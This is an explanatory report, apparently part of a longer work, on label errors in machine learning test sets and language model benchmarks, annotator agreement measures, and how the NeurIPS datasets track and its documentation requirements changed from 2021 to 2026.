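Contests like DataPerf judge training data by the test score of a model trained on it, so they only work if the test labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that the test sets of ten popular datasets had label error rates averaging at least 3.3 percent. The title overstates the damage, because correcting the labels hardly changed how models ranked on the full test sets.

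### What counted as a wrong label

Northcutt and colleagues took ten of the most cited datasets from a list on Wikipedia. ImageNet's test labels are secret, so they used its validation set, which most researchers test on. For the three datasets that had no separate test set, they examined all the data.

Because 60 million examples were too many to check by hand, Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to flag suspicious labels. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then reviewed each flagged example, except in QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, where workers reviewed only a random sample of those flagged. The workers saw the original label and the one the software suggested, and said whether the example matched the first, the second, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label alone, the label counted as wrong. The human checks cost $1,623.29.

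| Dataset | Where its labels came from | Labels flagged | Share of checked labels that were wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits that people had to copy | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Search words, checked by people | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Search words, checked by people | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Search words, checked by people | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
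| ImageNet | Search words, checked by crowd workers | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Words that players of a game had to draw | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | The online group where a message appeared | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | The film reviewer's own score | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | The customer's own star rating | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Majority vote of three listeners | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

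"Wrong" means different things in different test sets. An IMDB label records whether the reviewer gave the film a high or a low score, which the reviewer presumably knew, while the workers judged whether the text sounded positive. For 552 of the 725 IMDB labels counted as wrong, no answer got a majority among the five workers.

Similarly, only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set had a clear replacement. Those 1,428 make up 2.9 percent of the set. Of the other wrong labels, 597 belonged to pictures that showed both the labeled object and the suggested alternative, 293 to pictures that showed neither, and 598 to pictures on which the workers reached no majority.

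The 5.83 percent is also a minimum, because the software misses some errors. To estimate how many, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, some flagged and some not, averaging 67 seconds per judgment, compared with five for the workers. They rejected the labels of 41 percent of the flagged pictures and 16 percent of the others. Since 89 percent of the validation set was unflagged, counting the errors there raises the error rate by about 14 points, to nearly 20 percent. But over half of the newly found errors were pictures that showed both objects, and only a fifth had a better single label.

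ImageNet's creators found five label errors in 1,500 images, or 0.3 percent. Estimates of ImageNet's error rate range from 0.3 to 20 percent, depending on who checks and what they count as an error.

### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) explains how to find likely label errors using only the existing labels and a model's predictions. The model must predict each example without having trained on it, since it might otherwise have memorized a wrong label.

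The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class *j* is the average probability that the model gives to *j* for the examples that carry the label *j*:

t_j = average of p(j; x) over all examples x labeled j.

An example then counts as a member of class *j* if its probability for *j* is at least t_j. If it meets several thresholds, the method assigns it to the class with the highest probability, and if it meets none, the method leaves it out. Suppose there are eight photographs, four labeled "dog" and four labeled "fox".

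| Photograph | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | Dog |
| 2 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 3 | Dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fox |
| 5 | Fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | Fox |
| 6 | Fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fox |
| 7 | Fox | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 8 | Fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |

The threshold for dogs is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.75, and the threshold for foxes is 0.50. Photograph 7 shows why thresholds help. The model gives it a 0.60 probability of being a dog, but it usually gives dogs a higher probability, so this is weak evidence. The simpler check on the gearbox photographs, which questioned every label the model disagreed with, would have flagged it.

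The results go into a count table:

| | Counted as dog | Counted as fox |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dog | 3 | 1 |
| Labeled fox | 1 | 2 |

The off-diagonal entries are the likely errors. Because the method left out one of the four photographs labeled "fox", it scales that row up by 4/3, which gives 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 estimated errors among the eight labels. For the ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues scored each example by the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flagged the lowest-scoring examples, as many as the estimated number of errors. With these eight photographs they would flag two, photograph 8 (−0.80) and photograph 4 (−0.40).

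A large entry in the count table can also be a sign of a badly chosen list of classes. According to the MIT lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, ImageNet has two separate classes called "maillot". Even careful labelers could not have sorted those pictures correctly.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the individual picture. Under this assumption, a tiger is sensibly more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player", but a dark, blurry photograph of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. The method also flags unusual pictures with correct labels, such as a runway seen from inside a cockpit and labeled "airplane". Across the ten datasets, the workers rejected only about half of the flagged labels they checked. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports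 that on CIFAR-10 the errors found by confident learning did not match those that people recognized.

Northcutt and Athalye were affiliated with Cleanlab, which develops the software for this method. The human checks make the error rates less dependent on how well the software works.

### When corrected labels change the winner

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 existing models on ImageNet, and the models ranked in largely the same order with and without the wrong labels. They then scored the models only on the 1,428 pictures with a clear replacement label. With the original labels, a large network called NASNet ranked first at 19.6 percent accuracy and a small one called ResNet-18 ranked last at 6.5 percent. With the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first at 82.4 percent and NASNet ranked 29th at 66.3 percent.

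One possible explanation is that the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the test labels. A large network can learn these mistakes and so reproduce the wrong labels in the test set.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 correctly labeled photographs | 850 | 840 |
| Answers matching the wrong label on the other 60 | 30 | 10 |
| True answers on the other 60 | 25 | 48 |
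| Score with the original labels | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Score with the corrected labels | 87.5% | 88.8% |

The large model wins until someone fixes the labels. Let *d* be the large model's lead on correctly labeled photographs, *e* the small model's lead on the corrected ones, and *N* the share of the test set that needed correcting. The small model is really better if

N > d / (d + e).

In the example, *d* is 1.1 percentage points and *e* is 38.3, so the models swap ranks once 2.7 percent of the labels are wrong.

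Real models are rarely that close on correctly labeled pictures. Northcutt and colleagues simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labeled ImageNet pictures, and reported that ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 when the share of pictures with corrected labels rises from 2.9 to 9 percent. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures. ResNet-18 led by 8.7 points on the pictures with corrected labels, so it would overtake ResNet-50 at 9 percent only if ResNet-50 led by less than one point on the rest. ResNet-50 usually leads by about six points on ImageNet, which would put the change in ranking at around 40 percent.

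The 1,428 pictures may also favor models whose predictions resemble a ResNet-50's. The software used a ResNet-50's predictions to suggest labels, and these are the pictures for which its suggestion turned out to be right. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 had only 18 corrected pictures, too few to rank the 13 models tested.

These results mostly support Hardt's argument that model rankings stay reliable despite flaws in a benchmark. Wrong labels do more harm when someone reads a score as a measure of ability, or when two leading models differ by less than the label error rate.

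### Measuring agreement

The ImageNet experts at first agreed on only 77 percent of the pictures. They settled the rest together, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from pictures that were difficult or showed several things. But 77 percent is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

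κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two people read 100 online comments and mark the abusive ones. Both mark the same 5 comments, each marks another 5 that the other does not, and both leave 85 unmarked. They agree on 90 comments, so p_o is 0.90. Each marked 10 percent, so by chance they would both mark a comment 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time and both pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. That makes p_e 0.82, and

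κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

If they had instead agreed on 45 abusive comments and 45 harmless ones, they would still have agreed 90 percent of the time, but p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. In the first case, they agreed mainly because most comments were harmless, and they often disagreed about which ones were abusive.

Kappa measures how consistent labelers are with each other, and consistent labelers can still be wrong. Two inspectors who both pass dangerous scratches can have a kappa of 1. A low kappa could come from careless labelers, vague instructions or a question without a single right answer, and kappa alone is not enough to tell which.

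### Disagreement as information

The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that researchers were wrong to treat disagreement among annotators as a defect. They studied how people labeled medical sentences, deciding, for example, whether a sentence stated that a drug treats a disease. Some sentences say so plainly and others only hint at it. People disagree more about the vague ones, and a single label hides that difference. They also listed the belief that labels stay valid forever as one of seven myths about annotation. Aroyo later co-wrote the data cascades study.

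Ng, by contrast, advised finding where labelers disagree and writing a rule that removes the disagreement. That suits a factory that has to accept or reject each pill, but it works less well for labeling abusive comments. If most people from the group that a comment insults find it abusive and most other people don't, a majority vote makes the larger group's opinion the label, as if it were a fact.

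The alternative is to keep every annotator's label. CIFAR-10H does this for CIFAR-10's test images by recording how many people chose each label for each image. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained models to predict each annotator's answer separately on seven yes-or-no tasks. These models performed at least as well as models trained on a single combined label, and their uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreement more closely than standard estimates did.

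Keeping every label costs more, since each example needs several people, and it also keeps the careless mistakes. Asking annotators to discuss a sample of their disagreements, as the ImageNet experts did, helps separate these mistakes from real differences of opinion, because people usually correct a mistake when somebody points it out. By that standard, many of the IMDB labels counted as errors are probably differences of opinion.

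### Audits of language model benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers now test language models on exam-style questions, where a label error is a wrong answer in the answer key. The popular MMLU benchmark has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 of them and estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain errors. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they analyzed. They published the results as a separate benchmark, MMLU-Redux.

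Other researchers found a mistake in the MMLU-Redux corrections when they relabeled MMLU's high school mathematics questions for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). The two sets of labels agreed on 99 of the 100 questions they shared. In the remaining case, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The same group later reviewed GSM8K, a test of school mathematics with 1,319 problems. It examined the 219 problems that at least one strong model had missed, removed 110 as flawed and corrected the answers to 10. Together, the removed and corrected problems made up about 9 percent of the test.

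Researchers now use models to help find label errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find doubtful labels in TRUE, a benchmark about whether a text supports a statement. One text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled as unsupported. The models classified it as supported, and experts agreed.

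*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. If strong models miss a question that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. Of the questions the method flagged, 81 percent had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3 percent of the others.

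#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, mostly from academics. They paid prizes of up to $5,000 and accepted only questions that leading models failed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and that went to human reviewers.

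Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of label errors, because a model that answers correctly is still marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong answer keys. If the models solve 800 of the 970 correctly labeled questions, the remaining set contains 170 of those and all 30 mislabeled ones. The error rate has risen from 3 to 15 percent before any human review.

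FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted around 30 percent of the official answers and supported around half, while the rest depended on interpretation. FutureHouse used its own agent alongside human experts, so the audit also advertised its product. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse blamed the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

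HLE's organizers responded with their own audit. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole exam and about 18 percent for biology, chemistry and health. The organizers had also invited public corrections after release, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

A larger repair, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models. It accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the 73 percent of questions that were revised or marked uncertain did not all have wrong answers. One real error concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question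 asked how often the larger model accepts if the two models are the same. The official answer was less than always, on the grounds that different calculation routines on a graphics processor can give slightly different results, but in theory the larger model always accepts.

After the revisions, seven models gained 8 to 12 points on the full exam and stayed in the same order. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in first place. ImageNet showed the same pattern. Part of the gain may come from the method, because reviewers used models' answers to help decide which questions to revise, although experts made the final decisions.

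#### SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. It checks each fix by running tests, which serve as the labels. To repair the benchmark, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Two years later, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the full 500. Many tests required details that were missing from the problem descriptions. One required a function named "get_annotation", so it rejected every correct fix that used another name. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the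 benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best models already passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct work, but some have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes.

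Engineers did more than 2,000 individual reviews for OpenAI's two audits. That much skilled time spent checking test data suggests that at least one rich company now takes the problem seriously. But by the time OpenAI acted, the benchmarks had become standard and their flaws had affected many published scores.

### What it would take to measure data

The makers of a benchmark could publish an error rate based on a random sample, because checking only suspicious labels gives a minimum. The 95 percent margin around an error rate *p* found in *n* examples is roughly

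1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 400 examples and an error rate of 6 percent, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points either way. If two experts each spent 67 seconds per example, as the ImageNet reviewers did, they would need about 15 hours in total. For HLE, where one question might take an expert an hour, they would need 800 hours. Benchmark makers would also have to define a label error, since a picture of two objects could be counted as an error or not.

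An agreement figure should come with the number of annotators, their background, how common each label is, and preferably every individual answer. Other researchers could then recalculate kappa, look for groups of annotators who answer differently, or change the rule for combining votes.

Correcting labels after release needs its own budget. Grants and publications usually reward new datasets, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* points out that benchmark labels are rarely revisited after publication, while later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Corrections also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. Organizers could avoid some of this by storing every model's answers and rescoring them with the corrected labels instead of running the models again.

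When no maintainer has the money and authority to correct a benchmark, outsiders publish their own corrected versions under new names. HLE now exists in its original form, in FutureHouse's smaller set and in Alibaba's revision, and scores on the three cannot be compared directly.

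## The dataset track at NeurIPS, 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS is the largest of the three main machine learning conferences, and a paper there helps a researcher get a job. Until 2021 it published almost no papers about new datasets. That year it opened a separate track for them, and by 2024 about one in ten of its papers came from that track. Much of that growth seems to have been in data for testing models, and in 2026 the organizers renamed the track to put evaluation first.

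### Rules written for algorithms

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that recent conferences had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, so the two kinds together made up less than 1 percent of that total.

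Vanschoren and Yeung did not explain how they counted, and they probably left out papers that introduced a dataset along with a model. Even so, the share is very low. In relation extraction, 6.4 percent of papers were dataset papers.

One of their two reasons was that researchers were rewarded for record scores on popular benchmarks, which made results on little-known datasets from real applications harder to publish.

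The other reason was the reviewing rules. NeurIPS reviews papers double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This is easy for a paper on a new algorithm, but a collection of scans from one hospital may identify the hospital, and its makers cannot always move it to an anonymous website. Reviewers of dataset papers also have to check things that don't apply to algorithm papers, such as how people collected the data, whether it is biased, and whether it will stay available.

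Vanschoren and Yeung called the rules only part of the cause, but the rules are unusually simple to change because conference organizers can rewrite their own guidelines. Practitioners in the data cascades study wanted clients to pay for good data, which organizers cannot make them do.

### What the new track changed

In the new track, reviewers could know who the authors were. Authors had to submit extra material explaining how they collected and organized the data, what it contained, how to use it responsibly, and how they would keep it available. They could choose where to host the data but stayed responsible for maintaining it, for example if it turned out to violate someone's rights.

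The track also accepted audits of existing datasets, and papers on collecting or curating data even when the authors could not share the data. NeurIPS (2022) wanted reviews to be as strict as the main conference's but better suited to datasets and benchmarks.

Authors in the dataset track presented their papers alongside the main conference papers. The first year's papers had their own proceedings. Since 2022, the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*. This helps authors get professional credit, because a hiring committee sees the same conference name on a dataset paper as on a model paper. According to NeurIPS's 2024 call, authors could also still submit dataset papers to the main track under its usual rules.

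### Submissions and acceptances

The table's figures for the track come from its organizers, in Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021), NeurIPS (2022), NeurIPS (2023), NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The main-track figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. The number of papers the track accepted in 2025 is an estimate. It assumes the same acceptance rate as the main track, 24.5 percent, because the chairs wanted to follow the main track closely.

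| Year | Track submissions | Track acceptances | Track acceptance rate | Main-track acceptances | Track's share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 2,334 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 2,671 | 5.8% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 3,218 | 9.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 4,037 | 10.2% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | About 490 | 24.5% (assumed) | 5,290 | About 8.5% |

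Many of the first authors had probably started their work before the track existed and would otherwise have published elsewhere or not at all, so the jump from about 15 papers a year to 174 does not mean that data work grew more than tenfold. The track was announced in 2021 and its last deadline that year was August 23, which is often too little time to make a good dataset.

Submissions fell slightly in 2022, then more than doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024. In its early years the track had a higher acceptance rate than the main track, which accepts about a quarter of its submissions. The founders of the journal DMLR complained about how many dataset papers NeurIPS rejected in 2022, but the main track rejected a larger share that year, 74 percent. By 2024 the two tracks' acceptance rates were almost equal. If the dataset track had kept its 2022 rate, it would have accepted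 about 660 papers in 2024, or 14 percent of all papers accepted at NeurIPS.

The share of papers about data then seems to have fallen. The track's submissions rose by 10 percent in 2025, while the main track's rose by 38 percent, to 21,575. The track's share of submissions fell from 10.4 to 8.5 percent, and these figures don't depend on the estimate in the table. The chairs saw the slower growth as a sign that the track was becoming stable. It also means that model papers were growing faster again.

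The main track accepted 7,896 papers in 2026, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), an article from the cloud computing company Nebius. The renamed dataset track would need about 900 papers to match its 2024 share.

The track may not have caused all of the growth. In one analysis, Sokolov and Kogan excluded benchmark papers, which removed 440 of the 5,355 papers (8 percent) that ICLR, another of the three conferences, accepted in 2026. That share is close to the track's, even though ICLR's benchmark papers were in the same pool as its other papers. At ICML, the third conference, the same exclusion removed only 11 of 6,352 papers. The difference probably comes from how the conferences label their papers, since a real gap that large would be surprising.

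The organizers also needed far more people to read the papers. In 2021 the track had 548 reviewers and 33 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. In 2025 it had 2,680 reviewers and 281 area chairs.

Awards are another kind of credit. NeurIPS (2026) gave five best paper awards and four runner-up awards, of which the dataset track received one and two. That is a third of the awards, far more than the track's share of papers. But the track's chairs picked its winners from their own list of 15 candidates, so those papers did not compete with main-track papers.

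One of the main track's four best papers was also about data work. Camera traps and microphones produce far more recordings of animals than ecologists can check by hand, and Timm Haucke and four colleagues worked out which ones an expert should check first to learn where a species lives. Their conclusions came close to those from fully human-labeled data and required fewer expert checks than an untargeted review.

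### Back towards the main track's rules

After 2023 the organizers brought the dataset track closer to the main track, partly because more and more papers could have gone to either. In 2025 they adopted most of the main track's reviewing process for the dataset track, including its scoring system.

The main track's scores worked less well for datasets. The 2025 chairs explained that reviewers seldom find a dataset "technically incorrect", as they might a proof or an experiment, so the scores were high and close together. It is also hard to judge whether a dataset that fills a gap in a small research area is worth more than another one for a popular task. The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank the papers they handled and to explain in writing the merits of any that scored below the track's average.

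In 2026 the organizers made double-blind review the default again. Under the call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026), authors may choose single-blind review only if the paper centers on a dataset that they cannot fully anonymize for scientific or ethical reasons. The organizers connected the change to the track's broader scope, which now includes many papers without a new dataset. Double-blind review also makes it harder for reviewers to favor famous laboratories, which already make most of the widely used datasets. But it creates more work for people whose data is hard to anonymize, one of the problems the track was meant to solve.

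Some authors thought reviewers still judged data papers by the standards of model papers. In a survey after the 2025 decisions, a quarter of the 851 authors who replied said review quality needed to improve. Their complaints included too much weight on new methods and too little on real-world impact.

### From datasets to evaluations

In 2021 the organizers estimated that 55 percent of accepted papers introduced new datasets, 20 percent introduced benchmarks and 25 percent did both. NeurIPS reported that 84 percent of papers accepted in 2025 "introduced new datasets as part of benchmark or evaluation contributions".

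These figures are hard to compare because the 84 percent is ambiguous. If it covers only datasets made for testing, at most 16 percent of the 2025 papers could have offered a dataset for any other purpose, compared with up to 55 percent in 2021, which would be a large move away from training data. But the organizers may have meant that 84 percent introduced a dataset of any kind. The matching figure for 2021 is 80 percent, so that would mean almost no change. The first reading fits the wording better, and it fits the organizers' remark that the track, like the rest of the conference, had turned more towards evaluating language models.

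In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets, which made its emphasis on evaluation official. The organizers argued that what researchers measure, and how they interpret it, can affect a conclusion as much as the model's design (NeurIPS, 2026). Two groups may disagree about a model, they wrote, because they tested it differently or reported the tests differently. They added that the choice of test decides the result more often as more researchers work with the same widely available models. They wanted researchers to study evaluation itself, including by showing where existing benchmarks fail.

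The track still allows training datasets, but authors must now explain what claims a dataset can support, under what assumptions and with what limits, and how others should evaluate a model built with it. They must also say what problem the dataset addresses, however large it is.

Suppose a team records 500 hours of Yoruba speech to train speech recognition models. The team would have to say what the recordings should make possible, such as transcribing phone calls, and what would count as evidence of improvement. If everyone spoke in a quiet studio, the team should also say that good results would not show that a model works on a noisy street.

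The instructions to reviewers are the best evidence that training data lost ground. NeurIPS (2026) wrote, "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own." Under these instructions, a dataset counts as original if its subject, tasks or method of collection allow new claims about evaluation. Of the eight types of contribution that authors could choose from, five concern evaluation and three concern data. So a team with new training data, unlike one with a new test, has to justify its contribution indirectly, by how it could be used in a future test.

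It also usually takes less work to show that a test is useful than to show that training data is. A researcher can run 20 finished models on a new test in a few days, but has to train models to show that training data improves them. The rules don't require that experiment, but reviewers may well prefer a paper that has it.

However, the call still lists new datasets, better ways of collecting and curating data, and data-centric methods. It mostly requires an explanation, which a careful team should be able to give and which would help others avoid using the data for the wrong purpose. It does not require a new model or a record score. Training data seems to have lost some standing in the track, but it still has a place there.

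The effect on acceptances will take time to see. Authors now name their main type of contribution, so the organizers could publish the share of each type every year. Comparing the track's total size with earlier years will be less useful, because the organizers also invited evaluation papers that would previously have gone to the main track, and any growth in 2026 could come from those papers alone.

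### From datasheets to Croissant

*Dataset documentation* is a written or machine-readable record of how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. In the best-known proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues wanted the makers of every dataset to answer a list of questions about it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions into seven subjects: why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they processed it, how they distribute it, who maintains it, and what legal and ethical issues it raises.

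A datasheet for the defect dataset KolektorSDD2 would have recorded how its makers took the pictures. Anyone who wanted to inspect truck gears would find a warning in the datasheet's description of what the gearbox photographs contain.

Other researchers proposed similar records. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, for collections of text and speech, also include the annotators' backgrounds. Dataset nutrition labels summarize the main facts in a standard format, like the label on a packet of food.

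Datasheets are ordinary prose, so a program can't easily check them, and people can answer the same question in different ways. Croissant, a format developed by an open community project, puts information about a dataset into named fields in a file that software can read. A program can then quickly check whether the dataset has a license and load the data into common machine learning tools. Croissant also has a "responsible AI" extension, with fields for information such as how people collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content.

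NeurIPS introduced these requirements gradually. In 2021 it suggested formats such as datasheets. In 2022, according to Winata and colleagues, it required a valid license and some form of structured metadata describing the dataset. In 2024 it encouraged Croissant, but many authors found the tools hard to use.

By 2025 the main hosting websites could produce a Croissant file automatically, and the organizers made the file compulsory. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the organizers also required authors to host datasets where the data would stay available for a long time.

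### What authors and reviewers did

Most accepted papers in 2025 met the basic requirements. More than 80 percent hosted their data on one of four large websites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse and OpenML), and another 13 percent used their own. Of the first versions submitted, 11.9 percent had no license information, 4.9 percent had no description of the dataset and 3.5 percent had no web address.

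Very few submitters filled in the responsible-AI fields, although these come closest to the questions in a datasheet. This is likely because the hosting websites could produce the basic fields, but the responsible-AI fields need someone who knows how the data was collected and what is wrong with it.

For 2026 the organizers made the responsible-AI fields compulsory too. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal set of fields, including a dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use, and an online editor to help authors complete them. The organizers told reviewers to report empty or placeholder answers, and papers with such answers could be rejected without a full review.

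The requirement will almost certainly raise the number of completed fields, but the answers may not be informative, because an author in a hurry can write that a dataset "may contain biases" and pass an automatic check. The requirement also doesn't guarantee the details that Geiger and colleagues looked for in papers on Twitter posts, such as the labelers' instructions and pay. Under the 2026 guidelines, reviewers should look for confirmation of fair pay in studies of how people interact with AI. The compulsory checks for dataset papers don't include this, although reviewers can still raise ethical concerns.

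Reviewers seem to have liked the new system. Of the 155 who answered a survey in 2025, 77 percent said the datasets were easy to access, and 69 percent found the automated metadata reports useful. These reports checked, for example, whether links worked and required fields were present. Among the authors, 58 percent thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 15 percent saw little effect.

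However, 11 percent of the reviewers who answered the survey, about 17 people, said they had judged the datasets from the papers alone. Fewer than 6 percent of the track's reviewers responded. Those who skipped the data were probably also less likely to respond, so the true share may well be higher.

Peer review can catch a missing or badly described dataset much more easily than the kinds of label errors that audits have found in popular benchmarks. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong and a reviewer opens the dataset and reads 20 random examples, the chance of seeing no mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A reviewer who does see one may reasonably think it unimportant.

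For 2026 the organizers asked authors to include a small sample with any dataset larger than 4 gigabytes. This makes it easier to look at some of the data, although the authors choose the sample.

### How other conferences compare

NeurIPS asks for more documentation than the other large conferences do. Winata and colleagues compared the rules in force around 2025.

| Conference | Main subject | Documentation expected for datasets |
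|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS dataset track | Machine learning | Croissant file, license, long-term hosting and a checklist, all required |
| ICML and ICLR | Machine learning | No datasheet or checklist required |
| ACL and EMNLP | Language processing | A form and a datasheet, encouraged but not required |
| LREC | Language resources | Information about the dataset required, in no standard format |
| Interspeech | Speech | A checklist since 2024, covering size, languages, hours of audio and labels |
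| CVPR, ICCV and ECCV | Computer vision | Nothing required or actively encouraged |

Winata and colleagues argue that documentation is not enough, even at NeurIPS, because a datasheet describes a dataset but doesn't measure its quality. They propose DataRubrics, a ten-part set of criteria that includes where the data came from, who annotated it, what instructions the annotators had and who checked the result. For each part, a person or a language model picks one or more defined labels, gives a reason and cites the supporting passage in the paper.

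To try this out, they used one language model to find papers on datasets and benchmarks at eight conferences from 2021 to 2024, then had another, GPT-4.1 mini, apply the criteria to up to 100 papers per conference and year. The shares of papers with annotation guidelines and with some form of quality assurance rose at several conferences. CVPR had the lowest shares and improved only slightly in 2024.

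Winata and colleagues link CVPR's result to its lack of rules and want it to adopt rules like those at NeurIPS. That link is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since ICML and ICLR had no such rules and did better. Vision researchers may also write fewer instructions for simple labels, such as the name of an object. The comparison includes papers that only tested models on existing datasets and so would not need new annotation guidelines, and conferences may differ in how many of these papers they publish.

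At NeurIPS, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to have guidelines for collecting their data. Winata and colleagues take this to mean that the track's standards had influenced even researchers whose papers were rejected. It could equally mean that reviewers gave the guidelines little weight when deciding what to accept, which would disappoint anyone who hoped that careful data work would be rewarded.

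The criteria were also difficult to apply. Experts labeled 100 NeurIPS papers, and a second expert reviewed each set of labels. When the researchers later rechecked 100 of the labels with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, they found that 26 percent were still wrong. Experts often missed small details in a paper or mistook human-written annotations for machine-written ones. Some of these errors occurred because papers described their methods unclearly.

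Another limitation of DataRubrics is that it works from the text of the paper, as did the reviewers who never opened the data. A team that carefully describes how it produced bad labels could therefore score well. NeurIPS banned reviewers in the 2026 track from using language models at any point in their reviews, so they could not have used one to apply DataRubrics.

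## Open web corpora for language models: DataComp, DCLM and FineWeb

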